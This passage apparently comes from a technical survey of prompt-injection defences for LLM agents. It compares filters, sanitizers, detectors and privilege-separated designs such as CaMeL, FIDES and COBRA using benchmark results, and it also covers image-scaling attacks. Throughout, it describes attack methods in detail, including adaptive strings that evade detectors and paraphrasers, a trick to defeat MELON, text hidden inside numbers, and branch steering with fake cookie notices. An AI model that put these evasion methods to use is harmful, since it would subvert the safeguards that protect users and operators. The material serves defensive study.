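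On WorkArena, this filtering removed over half of each page on average and lowered success by 0.4 to 9.7 points, depending on which small model did the filtering. With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, success on 381 WebArena tasks fell from 36.5% to 32.3% when the agent ran on GPT-4.1, and from 44.6% to 39.9% when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The extra model call raised the average time per step from 2.5 to 10.1 seconds.

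When the filtered agent failed at a task that the unfiltered one completed, it had usually got stuck in a loop. In one case, the small model kept the listing for a tablet computer but dropped the button that opened its colour and storage options. The agent scrolled up and down looking for them until it ran out of steps.

For the security tests, Kerboua and colleagues used a variant, DefenseFocusAgent, whose small model also receives a warning about attacks. They ran 114 tasks on WebArena's discussion forum and planted instructions in either a banner or a pop-up window. For comparison, they tested an agent with no filter and one with a separate guard model. All figures are percentages.

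| Attack | Agent | GPT-4.1: attacks succeeded | GPT-4.1: tasks completed | Claude 3.7: attacks succeeded | Claude 3.7: tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No filter | – | 51.8 | – | 61.4 |
| | Guard | – | 46.5 | – | 55.3 |
| | DefenseFocusAgent | – | 51.8 | – | 61.4 |
| Banner | No filter | 32.4 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 55.2 |
| | Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | DefenseFocusAgent | 0.9 | 42.1 | 2.6 | 51.8 |
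| Pop-up | No filter | 90.4 | 0 | 81.6 | 2.6 |
| | Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | DefenseFocusAgent | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The filter stopped nearly all of these attacks, with no measured loss in performance when there was no attacker. The guard stopped all of them, but the agent then completed nothing. Under the pop-up attack, the filtered agent also completed almost nothing. The planted instruction was part of the button that closed the pop-up, so the filter removed the button too. The agent couldn't see or close the pop-up, which blocked everything underneath. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the instruction but keeping the button.

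The few banner attacks that succeeded happened on nearly empty pages. When the agent followed a dead link or opened a single image, the planted text made up most of what the filter could select from. An attacker who can send the agent to such a page could exploit this.

Kerboua and colleagues included the added warning every time they attacked FocusAgent, so their results can't separate the effect of keeping only relevant lines from the effect of telling a model to look out for attacks.

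These tests also did not adapt the attacks to the filter. The banners and pop-ups came from fixed templates in DoomArena, a toolkit for attacking agents. To beat a relevance filter, an attacker has to make the planted text look like part of the task. A revised version of the paper adds an attack of this kind, which plants a goal built from the same template as the user's own. If the user wants to upvote the newest post in one forum, the planted goal might name a different forum. The revised conclusion limits the finding of strong performance to "certain types of attacks", a qualification missing from an earlier version.

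It is also hard to decide how cautious the filter should be. FocusAgent's instructions tell the small model to keep any line it is unsure about. On the forum tasks without an attacker, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time under this rule, 47.8% when the instructions told the small model to discard freely, and 39.5% when they didn't mention doubtful lines. Some of that variation is noise, since there were only 114 tasks. But keeping doubtful lines also helps an attacker, who only has to make the small model unsure about a planted line rather than convince it that the line is relevant.

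### Rewriting the text

A filter can instead have a language model paraphrase each page or message before the agent reads it. Paraphrasing is meant to stop attacks that depend on exact wording. Automated searches for attacks often produce near-nonsense strings that steer one particular model, and small changes can stop them from working.

A plainly worded instruction, however, can survive paraphrasing, because a faithful paraphrase preserves its meaning. Wang and colleagues tested paraphrasing on GPT-4o-mini agents that had to base their actions on what they read. The agents completed about as many tasks as before but were barely more secure. Summarizing discards more than paraphrasing, so the attacker must also make the instruction seem important enough to include. If the summary consists only of numbers or fixed choices, it can't include the instruction.

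An attacker who knows about the paraphrasing can get even the nonsense strings through it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did this with two strings, one to steer the agent and one to make the paraphrasing model reproduce the first string unchanged. They used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Strings optimised without regard to the paraphrasing succeeded in 53% of cases on Vicuna and 8% on Llama, while the adapted strings succeeded in 79% and 54%.

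### Deleting suspected instructions

Other filters try to find the planted instruction. Some block the whole message when they detect one, and others remove the suspicious part and pass on the rest. Researchers usually test these filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. AgentDojo inserts instructions into the material the agent reads, then checks whether the agent carried them out.

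In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) filtered tool outputs with a language model they call the Sanitizer. It receives the user's task and each tool's output, removes anything that resembles a planted instruction, and returns the rest.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to mark every word that is part of an instruction to an AI system, whether or not the instruction is malicious. A program then deletes the marked words. If an email asks its recipient to post an application form, the program keeps that request but deletes any instruction to the recipient's email assistant. Because the model doesn't have to distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones, Das and colleagues could train one version on 4,000 harmless texts alone.

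Both teams tested agents running GPT-4o against AgentDojo's standard attack. The figures are percentages:

| Study | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| | Detector | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| | Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Das and colleagues | None | 69.1 | 46.9 | 34.7 |
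| | Detector that blocks the agent | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| | Deletes suspected attacks | 79.4 | 54.0 | 21.9 |
| | Deletes instructions to AI, trained on harmless text | 74.2 | 63.0 | 5.8 |
| | The same, also trained on attacks | 77.3 | 63.8 | 3.5 |

Each defence can be compared only with others in the same study, because the undefended agents differ so much between the two studies. In both, deleting part of a message worked far better than blocking. The blocking detector in the study by Das and colleagues stopped every attack, but it flagged so much harmless material that the agent completed only seven of its 97 ordinary tasks. Deleting all instructions to AI systems stopped many more attacks than deleting only those that looked malicious. The apparent gains in ordinary tasks may be noise, since a difference of eight percentage points is only about eight tasks.

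How much protection a filter can add depends on the agent's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted instructions in only 5.0% of cases without a defence. The best version of CommandSans lowered that to 0.7%, and ordinary task completion fell from 88.7% to 84.5%.

The Sanitizer did less well on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where it lowered attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that many of the remaining attacks asked for something harmless, which the benchmark still counts as a success for the attacker. They also warn that the standard attacks on these benchmarks are so weak that almost any defence looks good. They therefore built a stronger attack that, as its last step, uses a language model to revise the planted text in response to the defence. They report that this attack exposes failures the standard ones miss.

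A rule against all instructions to AI systems can block instructions that users want an agent to follow, such as the installation steps in a software project's documentation. AgentDojo doesn't measure this loss. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences in their survey could not support tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads. Existing benchmarks contain no such tasks, so defences that suppress most of what an agent reads score well on them.

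A filter must also catch an attack before the agent acts on it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) points out that scanning a file can keep a planted instruction from the model, but scanning a bank's confirmation of a transfer can't undo the transfer. In that paper's small banking test, four of six attacks succeeded whether or not the detector PromptGuard scanned tool outputs, though six attacks are too few to support a general conclusion.

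### When the attacker knows about the filter

Adaptive attacks have broken many text filters, much as they broke the coarsening defences for pictures. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences, three of them detectors, and adaptive attacks succeeded against each one in more than half of the test cases. Their method adds a string of text to the planted instruction and optimises it both to steer the agent and to evade the detector. A detector trained to recognise planted instructions caught 61% of them in their original form. With the optimised strings added, it caught 1% of those aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama.

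Another detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of the near-nonsense strings from an ordinary search, so Zhan and colleagues switched to a search that builds readable text, and the detector's rate fell to 1%. It had never caught the original instructions, which were in normal English.

These attacks required full access to the agent's model and the detector, and they targeted small models that were easier to steer than the best ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that text optimised against small open models did not work on GPT-5. Text optimised by querying GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time, rising to 30% when the attacker could make four independent attempts. Those agents had no filter, so a low success rate behind a filter may be due more to the model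 than to the filter. A rate based on single attempts also understates the danger from an attacker who can send several emails.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used a search that needs no access to a model's internals. One language model writes a text to plant, the researchers run the defended agent on it, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. The first model then uses the scores of earlier attempts to write new versions. The attack on detectors also used the detector's verdict and confidence as feedback.

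On 80 AgentDojo cases, this search succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Google's commercial service Model Armor, and a detector from Protect AI, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like routine office policy, describing an extra step that the user's request supposedly required. A detector that flagged such texts would also have to flag a lot of ordinary business writing. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

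Detectors that rely on a secret did no better. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the tool output must have prompted it, so MELON reports an attack. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without using any information about how MELON worked. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON could write an instruction that applied only when the agent was not summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

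Even if an operator hides a detector's confidence, attackers can often find it by running the detector themselves, since all four detectors except Model Armor are publicly available. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which defences it had, if any. They beat every challenge. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in each case.

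Nasr and colleagues did not test FocusAgent, the Sanitizer or CommandSans. But most of the 12 defences they did test had reported attack success rates near zero, and at least one kind of adaptive attack defeated each of the 12. A rate near zero on a benchmark's standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter would withstand someone trying to beat it. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using because they are easy to install and stop some careless or opportunistic attacks.

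### False information without an instruction

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent by changing information it needs, without planting an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill using the account number on the invoice, and the attacker changes the number. Or suppose the user asks it to book an outdoor table if the forecast is dry, and the attacker alters the forecast. In both cases, there is no command for a filter to delete, and the agent has to read the altered text to do the task.

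Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around such cases. They tested eight defences, four that change the text given to the model and four that restrict or check the agent's actions. Some checks on actions nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent use a forbidden tool. Even the strongest defences did little against false facts and altered values, because the resulting action was of a kind the user had authorised.

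*SPILLWAY* (2026) covers part of this gap by combining a filter with a check on the targets of the agent's actions. The filter removes text that resembles an instruction. The check applies to any address, account number or channel name that appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. Unless the user has left the choice to the agent, the agent may use such a value only if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for that kind of value and it doesn't also appear in free text. An account number that an attacker types into the body of an email would fail this check, even if the email contained no instruction.

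The check can't detect false information sent to a permitted recipient. If an attacker plants a false delivery date in a message and the user asks the agent to pass the date on to a customer, the agent will send the false date, and the check will allow it because the customer is a permitted recipient.

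## Passing only numbers and fixed choices to the model that acts

A filter that passes on free text can also pass on a planted instruction. A system can avoid this by using two language models: a reading model that processes untrusted text but has no tools, and an acting model that has tools and chooses actions but never sees the text.

### A reader without tools and an actor without the text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split, with a third component, the controller, which is ordinary software. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

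1. The acting model asks the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the acting model only that name.
2. The acting model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reading model and stores its summary as VAR2.
3. The acting model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

An instruction in the email could corrupt the summary, but it can't reach the acting model. That model receives the same two names whatever the email contains, so all possible emails form a single cell.

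Text hidden from the acting model can still supply the details of its actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in the pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, but an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's instead. The controller then sends the document to the attacker, even though the acting model's plan was correct.

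DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds checks on where each value came from. The acting model writes its whole plan as a short program before the system opens the notes. The software that runs the program records each value's sources. If the recipient's address came from an untrusted source and isn't already on a trusted list, the software can ask the user to approve the email. Somebody has to write and maintain rules like this, and users who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

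### Why some tasks need an answer back

An agent can complete some tasks without using the untrusted text to choose its actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending someone a summary of three emails is an example. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if one of the emails asks for it is data-dependent, so the model that acts can't do it reliably without learning something about the emails.

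Their system, FIDES, labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted data in variables. Its rules block a sensitive action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. For the calendar task, the acting model can query the reading model about whether any email contains a meeting request and receive only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model puts the meeting's details in a variable, which goes straight to the calendar. The rules can be more lenient with a yes or no than with free text, because it carries only one bit of untrusted information.

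Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the benchmark misjudged, and the percentage of ordinary tasks each design completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
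| Ordinary, with rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Hides all tool results, no reading model | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| FIDES, without rules | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding every result stopped all the attacks, even without rules, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The loss was largest in banking and workplace chat, where over 40% of the tasks are data-dependent. FIDES recovered part of the loss, but without rules it still allowed 21 attacks because its acting model could open a variable and read the raw text.

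The version of FIDES in these tests did not limit replies to yes, no or a fixed list, because few AgentDojo tasks needed that. The results therefore don't show how much an agent can do when it receives only such replies.

### Three agents that receive typed answers

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their reading model can return only whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. It can return several of these at once in a short array. As in Willison's pattern, it can also store free text in variables that the acting model can't read.

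They built three agents for tasks in which the acting model must learn something from untrusted text.

The shopping agent searches an online store and buys one product. Customers write the reviews, so any customer could plant an instruction in one. For each review, the reading model returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The agent takes the median of each score, counts the reviews, and uses these figures with the rest of the product page to decide what to do. In the attack, one review contained a fake alert that the product was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

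The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The reading model turns the email thread into a list of times the other person suggested, each chosen from 63 one-hour slots between 8:00 and 17:00 over seven days. It stores the meeting's description in a variable. The acting model compares the suggested times with the user's calendar, then either books one or proposes others. A separate model writes the reply without seeing the thread. The attacker in this test asked for all the user's calendar data, including event descriptions.

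The bug-fixing agent repairs software in response to a report that anyone could have written. It needs a longer procedure:

1. The reading model studies the report and a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 categories of bug, one of three levels of difficulty, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".
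2. A program replaces each file number with the file's name.
3. A planning model, which hasn't seen the report, uses this information and a clean copy of the code to write three possible plans in ordinary language.
4. A judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The acting model receives the list of places and the chosen plan, and edits a clean copy of the code.

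Steps 3 and 4 let the report influence a detailed plan without contributing any words to it. An attacker who controlled the judge could make it pick the worst of the three plans but couldn't make it write a new one. The attack on this agent added a request to create an unrelated file.

The table shows the results as percentages. The first two agents ran on GPT-4o and the third on GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
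|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the planted sentences never reached the acting model. Jacob and colleagues ran the attacks mainly to confirm this. All three attacks gave the agent an instruction, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to manipulate the scores, times or line numbers instead.

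### Why only bug fixing became harder

The calendar agent needs little from an email except a time, which a list of slots can fully express. The meeting's description can go into the calendar without affecting any decision, so the acting model loses almost nothing it could use.

A bug report often explains what the software should have done, which is hard to express as a category and some line numbers. Suppose a user reports that a function returns an error when a search finds nothing, and that it should return an empty list instead. The reading model can point to the function and choose "missing or incorrect return value", but it can't pass on the correct value, so the acting model has to work that out from the code. The defended agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues also attribute this loss to the importance of natural language in bug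 reports.

They expect stronger models to improve the defended agent. That may not narrow the gap, because stronger web agents lost more performance than weak ones when Enomoto and colleagues gave them compact pages.

The shopping result is weaker evidence that typed answers don't reduce the agent's performance. The test used WebShop, a research environment whose store has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o. WebShop scores a purchase by how well the product matches the user's request, not by its reviews, so an agent that saw no reviews might have done equally well. A test in which good and bad products differed only in their reviews would show whether two medians can adequately replace the text.

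The tests could also have missed small losses. The calendar test had 100 email threads, so each success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Counting the messages an attacker can choose

When the model that acts receives only numbers and fixed choices, the possible messages are few enough to count. If a message has several fields, the number of possible messages, M, is the product of the number of options in each field. One message then carries at most log₂ M bits of information. For example, two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 allow 11 × 11 = 121 messages, or about 7 bits.

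The table applies this to the three designs. For bug fixing, it assumes 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each. The last row is for comparison.

| What crosses | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One calendar slot | 63 | 6 |
| Two review scores | 121 | 7 |
| An array of up to three calendar slots | 254,080 | 18 |
| Bug category, difficulty and one place in the code | about 5 × 10¹² | 42 |
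| Bug category, difficulty and five places in the code | about 7 × 10⁵⁴ | 182 |
| 100 characters of lower-case letters and spaces | about 10¹⁴³ | 475 |

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a similar formula for any fixed check between a language model and the tools it calls. If the check lets through one of D values or one extra outcome, each message carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. With 63 slots and the extra outcome "no time suggested", the limit is 6 bits. This limit applies to each message, so an attacker who sends ten emails could convey up to 60 bits.

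The count proves that an attacker who controls the reading model can only choose a message from the list, however persuasive or well hidden their text is. This holds against adaptive attacks too, as long as the software rejects any reply that isn't on the list.

Restricting messages to a fixed list doesn't guarantee that every message on the list is harmless. If an assistant pays a bill whenever it receives a yes, an attacker needs to control only that one bit to get paid.

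A short list of possible inputs makes the damage easier to check. For one product and one user request, a tester could give the acting model all 121 pairs of scores and see what it does each time, much as Chen and colleagues checked every picture an attacker could produce. Nobody could do this with 10⁵⁴ bug reports. Even with 121 pairs, the tester would have to try each one more than once, because language models respond with some randomness.

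### How numbers can spell out an instruction

Jacob and colleagues argue that whole numbers and decimals are safe because they can't contain a command. That is true of a score from 0 to 10 but not of numbers in general. Computers store letters as numbers, and in the most common code "delete" is 100, 101, 108, 101, 116, 101. An array with no length limit could spell out a whole sentence, which a capable language model might decode, so the paper limits the length of arrays.

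Even a single number can hold text if its length isn't limited. The ASCII codes for "delete", written one after another, form the number 100101108101116101, and a longer number could hold a longer instruction. A decimal can also hide text in its digits. The acting model might not decode such a number or obey the result, but that protection would depend on the model's behaviour rather than on the design. Ordinary software should therefore enforce a minimum, a maximum and a fixed number of decimal places for every number.

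Lists of choices need similar care. A designer who writes the choices in advance can check each one. If the software instead builds the list from links on an untrusted page, an attacker can write the choices.

### Choosing a harmful value from the permitted ones

Jacob and colleagues define prompt injection as input that makes a model deviate from its task, and they exclude attacks that mislead it with false information. An attacker can still get the reading model to return a permitted but false value. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an agent that looks for invoices to send to an accounting department. One model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model mark it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent search for other files. Beurer-Kellner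 and colleagues point out that the attacker could have achieved the same thing by planting a real invoice.

The shopping agent's medians limit this kind of manipulation when most reviews are honest. Suppose five honest reviews receive support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker adds reviews that all score 0:

| False reviews | Median | Mean |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.8 |
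| 2 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.7 |

One false review doesn't change the median. As long as honest reviews outnumber false ones, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. With six false reviews against five honest ones, the attacker can set the median to any value from 0 to 10, and if a new product has no other reviews, one false review is enough.

This protection only works if the reading model processes each review separately. If it read them all together, an instruction in one review could determine every score. The relevance score doesn't help much against false reviews, because the attacker can influence it too. The design also calculates the two medians independently, so a review that scores 0 for relevance still counts towards the median for support.

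People can already lower a product's rating by posting bad reviews. Planted instructions could make this harder to notice, because a review could look like praise to a human moderator but contain text that makes the reading model return 0.

In the calendar design, an attacker can use permitted values to gradually work out the user's schedule, by repeatedly rejecting the free times the agent proposes. The test wouldn't have counted this as a leak, because it looked only for a secret phrase from the event descriptions. FIDES has a similar limit. Its rules control where data goes, but Costa and colleagues note that an attacker who can watch the agent's actions may still infer a little about the data behind them.

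### Text that doesn't go through the reading model

The guarantee covers only the text the reading model replaces. The shopping agent's acting model still sees the product's full title and description. On a site where anyone can sell, a dishonest seller could put an instruction in either one. The agent would need to reduce that text to typed values too, or the operator would have to trust every seller.

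A typed value can also point the acting model to raw text. In the bug-fixing design, a file number takes only 12 bits, but the acting model may then open that file and read everything in it. If an outsider had once contributed a file containing a planted instruction, a false bug report could lead the acting model to that file.

Stored text can cause the same problem later. The calendar agent puts a meeting's description into the user's calendar without showing it to the acting model, but the acting model reads the calendar when it arranges the next meeting. Unless the software hides descriptions that came from outsiders, an instruction planted in one email thread could take effect in another. The published test couldn't reveal this because it handled each thread separately.

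Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed a system for agents that remember earlier requests, such as one that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the acting model receives only a notice that a stored invoice exists. The contents keep their untrusted label, so the system's data-flow rules can stop an attacker's account number from reaching the payment tool. The attack success rate was 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several related requests. However, the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks under the rules. On AgentDojo it completed 29.0% with them and 53.0% without, and on the other version 35.3% with them and 62.5% without. Many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information, which the rules restrict.

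A database can apply a simpler rule before any text reaches a model. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a policy that marks new entries as unsafe until a person or program has checked them. The database drops any row of results that an unsafe entry contributes to. The policy covers every agent that uses the database, but an entry that wrongly passes the check reaches the agent as free text.

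### A fixed format is not enough

Several systems make the reading model reply in a fixed format, usually JSON, which organises data into named fields. This limits what an attacker can send only if the contents of each field are limited too. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), the reading model passes on a sender, a subject, a summary and a list of actions. The paper argues that this format removes the persuasive framing around a planted instruction. The reading model also can't send email itself, which does restrict an attacker, but the summary is free text, so the instruction can still reach the acting model.

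*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps raw tool outputs out of the main agent's memory and passes it only replies that fit a specified format. Removing the raw text matters because an instruction that arrives early stays in the agent's memory and can influence every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls, planted instructions succeeded against an undefended agent 60.5% of the time if they arrived with the first result, but only 5.9% if they arrived with the third.

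Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%. With further checks, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 63.5% without it. These results are strong, but they don't guarantee security. The models that read tool outputs can also request further tool calls, which gives an attacker a route that wouldn't exist if those models had no tools.

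### Steering an agent among permitted branches

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need many small answers from the reading model, such as whether a page has loaded, whether a pop-up is in the way and where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the acting model write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. During the task, a reading model examines the screen and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and each answer selects a branch.

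The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Forty yes-or-no answers allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, roughly a trillion. A real plan has fewer paths because many branches exclude one another, but there are still too many for anyone to check them all, even if each answer carries only one bit.

An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but may be able to choose which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the page's code caught some static advertisements but missed others whose code the attacker could disguise. A second model had trouble telling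 fake notices from real ones.

Planning without seeing the screen also makes the agent much less capable. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that decides before the task starts which sites, tools and values each branch can use. Separate software then checks every web request and tool call against those limits. If a false answer sends the agent down the wrong branch, the agent still can't send data to a site that the branch doesn't permit.

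On the paper's benchmark of 101 tasks, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with only the split between models. They never succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the agent with only the split. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the resulting action breaks the limits in force, which COBRA is designed to enforce, so a harmful action within those limits would not count.

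The limits also have to be specific. In a test on two websites, COBRA at first restricted only which sites the agent could contact. It blocked all five attacks that sent data elsewhere but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment, which these checks can't evaluate.

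Some harmful choices never appear in a request. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy an item if it costs no more than $50. If the shop's checkout request contains only the item number, COBRA must rely on the price that the reading model reads from the screen. An attacker who can display a false price there could trigger the purchase with a number in the permitted format.

The drop in performance from using COBRA is clearer when the same model fills both roles. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model completed 38.8%. A strong planner paired with a small screen-reading model completed 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for the small model alone, but much of that gain probably comes from adding the stronger model.

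Splitting the work among more agents doesn't remove branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call one another. Untrusted data can't add a new path to the overall plan, but it can still determine which of two prepared requests one agent sends to another.

For any tool that changes something, *CapLite* (2026) treats recipients, accounts and amounts as sensitive and requires each to exactly match a value in the user's request. An attacker therefore can't redirect a payment or increase it. Dates and times have looser rules, so if the user asks the agent to find a bill's due date, a false date in the bill could still change when the payment goes out.

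## Checking whether the coarsening step adds new weaknesses

A coarsening step is a program that processes data an attacker may control, so adding one creates another entry point, even if it also shrinks the reachable set. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, 2023) makes this point about routine data preparation, such as resizing pictures for a classifier or converting text to lower case.

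The step's output may also differ from what a person would see in the original. For example, Xu and colleagues described a grey rectangle that rounding turns into a black-and-white picture of the attacker's choice. A cell can contain raw observations that look completely different to people, and an attacker can pick the most innocent-looking one. Someone who checks a picture before giving it to an agent may then approve it without seeing the content the agent will act on.

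### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Shrinking a picture is one of the most common kinds of coarsening, because many image models accept only one size. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and ignores the rest. Suppose a program halves the width and height of this four-by-four picture, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

```
200  200  200  200
200    0  200    0
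200  200  200  200
200    0  200    0
```

If the program keeps the bottom-right pixel of each two-by-two block, the result is entirely black, although three quarters of the original is light grey. The other 12 pixels could have any values without changing the result. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) calls such ignored areas "camouflaging regions", because an attacker can fill them with whatever they want a person to see.

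A program that averages each block instead would return 150, a slightly darker grey. The difference between the methods grows as the picture shrinks further. The table shows the results when an attacker changes only the sampled pixels of a uniform picture from 200 to 0.

| Reduction in width and height | Share of pixels changed | Shift in each output pixel, sampling | Shift in each output pixel, averaging |
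|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 25% | 200 | 50 |
| 4 times | 6.3% | 200 | 12.5 |
| 8 times | 1.6% | 200 | 3.1 |

Xiao, Chen and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) that this weakness affected widely used systems. They made a picture that looked like sheep to people but became a picture of a wolf when a program shrank it. Baidu's online image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence. Similar attacks worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, even though the attackers could not see how those services resized pictures. Only a few resizing methods are common, so an attacker can find the right one by trial and error.

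In these attacks, the classifier receives a real picture of a wolf and labels it correctly, so the attacks don't exploit any flaw in the classifier. Even a classifier that perfectly resisted small changes would give the same answer.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the problem to scaling methods that ignore most pixels or give them little weight. Methods with the same name can differ in safety. In the versions they examined, "bilinear" scaling in the software libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window two pixels wide, regardless of the picture's original size. In a third library, Pillow, the window widened as the picture shrank more. When Quiring and colleagues showed attacked pictures to 36 people, they missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the pictures shrank more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear scaling, people always spotted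 the hidden picture.

Area scaling, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight, was the safest existing method tested. Two attacks designed specifically for it still made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the hidden picture became visible. An attacker can therefore still choose what the model receives under area scaling, but the full-size picture has to look like the shrunken one.

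Quiring and colleagues also offer a repair for systems that must keep a vulnerable scaling method. Before shrinking a picture, a program replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also use. An attacker then has to change about half the pixels in a neighbourhood to control the result. The repair restored the correct label for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and changed the label of about 1% of ordinary ones. It also withstood an attack designed to beat it, because changing even 20% of the pixels left obvious traces.

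This record against adaptive attacks is better than that of most of the coarsening defences in earlier sections. Quiring and colleagues attribute it to scaling being simple enough to analyse completely, unlike a neural network. But the repair removes only the weakness that scaling adds. Changing every pixel in a block by the same small amount shifts the block's average by that amount, so ordinary attacks on the classifier still work. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most existing scaling defences ineffective against attacks that target the scaling method, its defence and the classifier together.

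### Hidden instructions in deployed products

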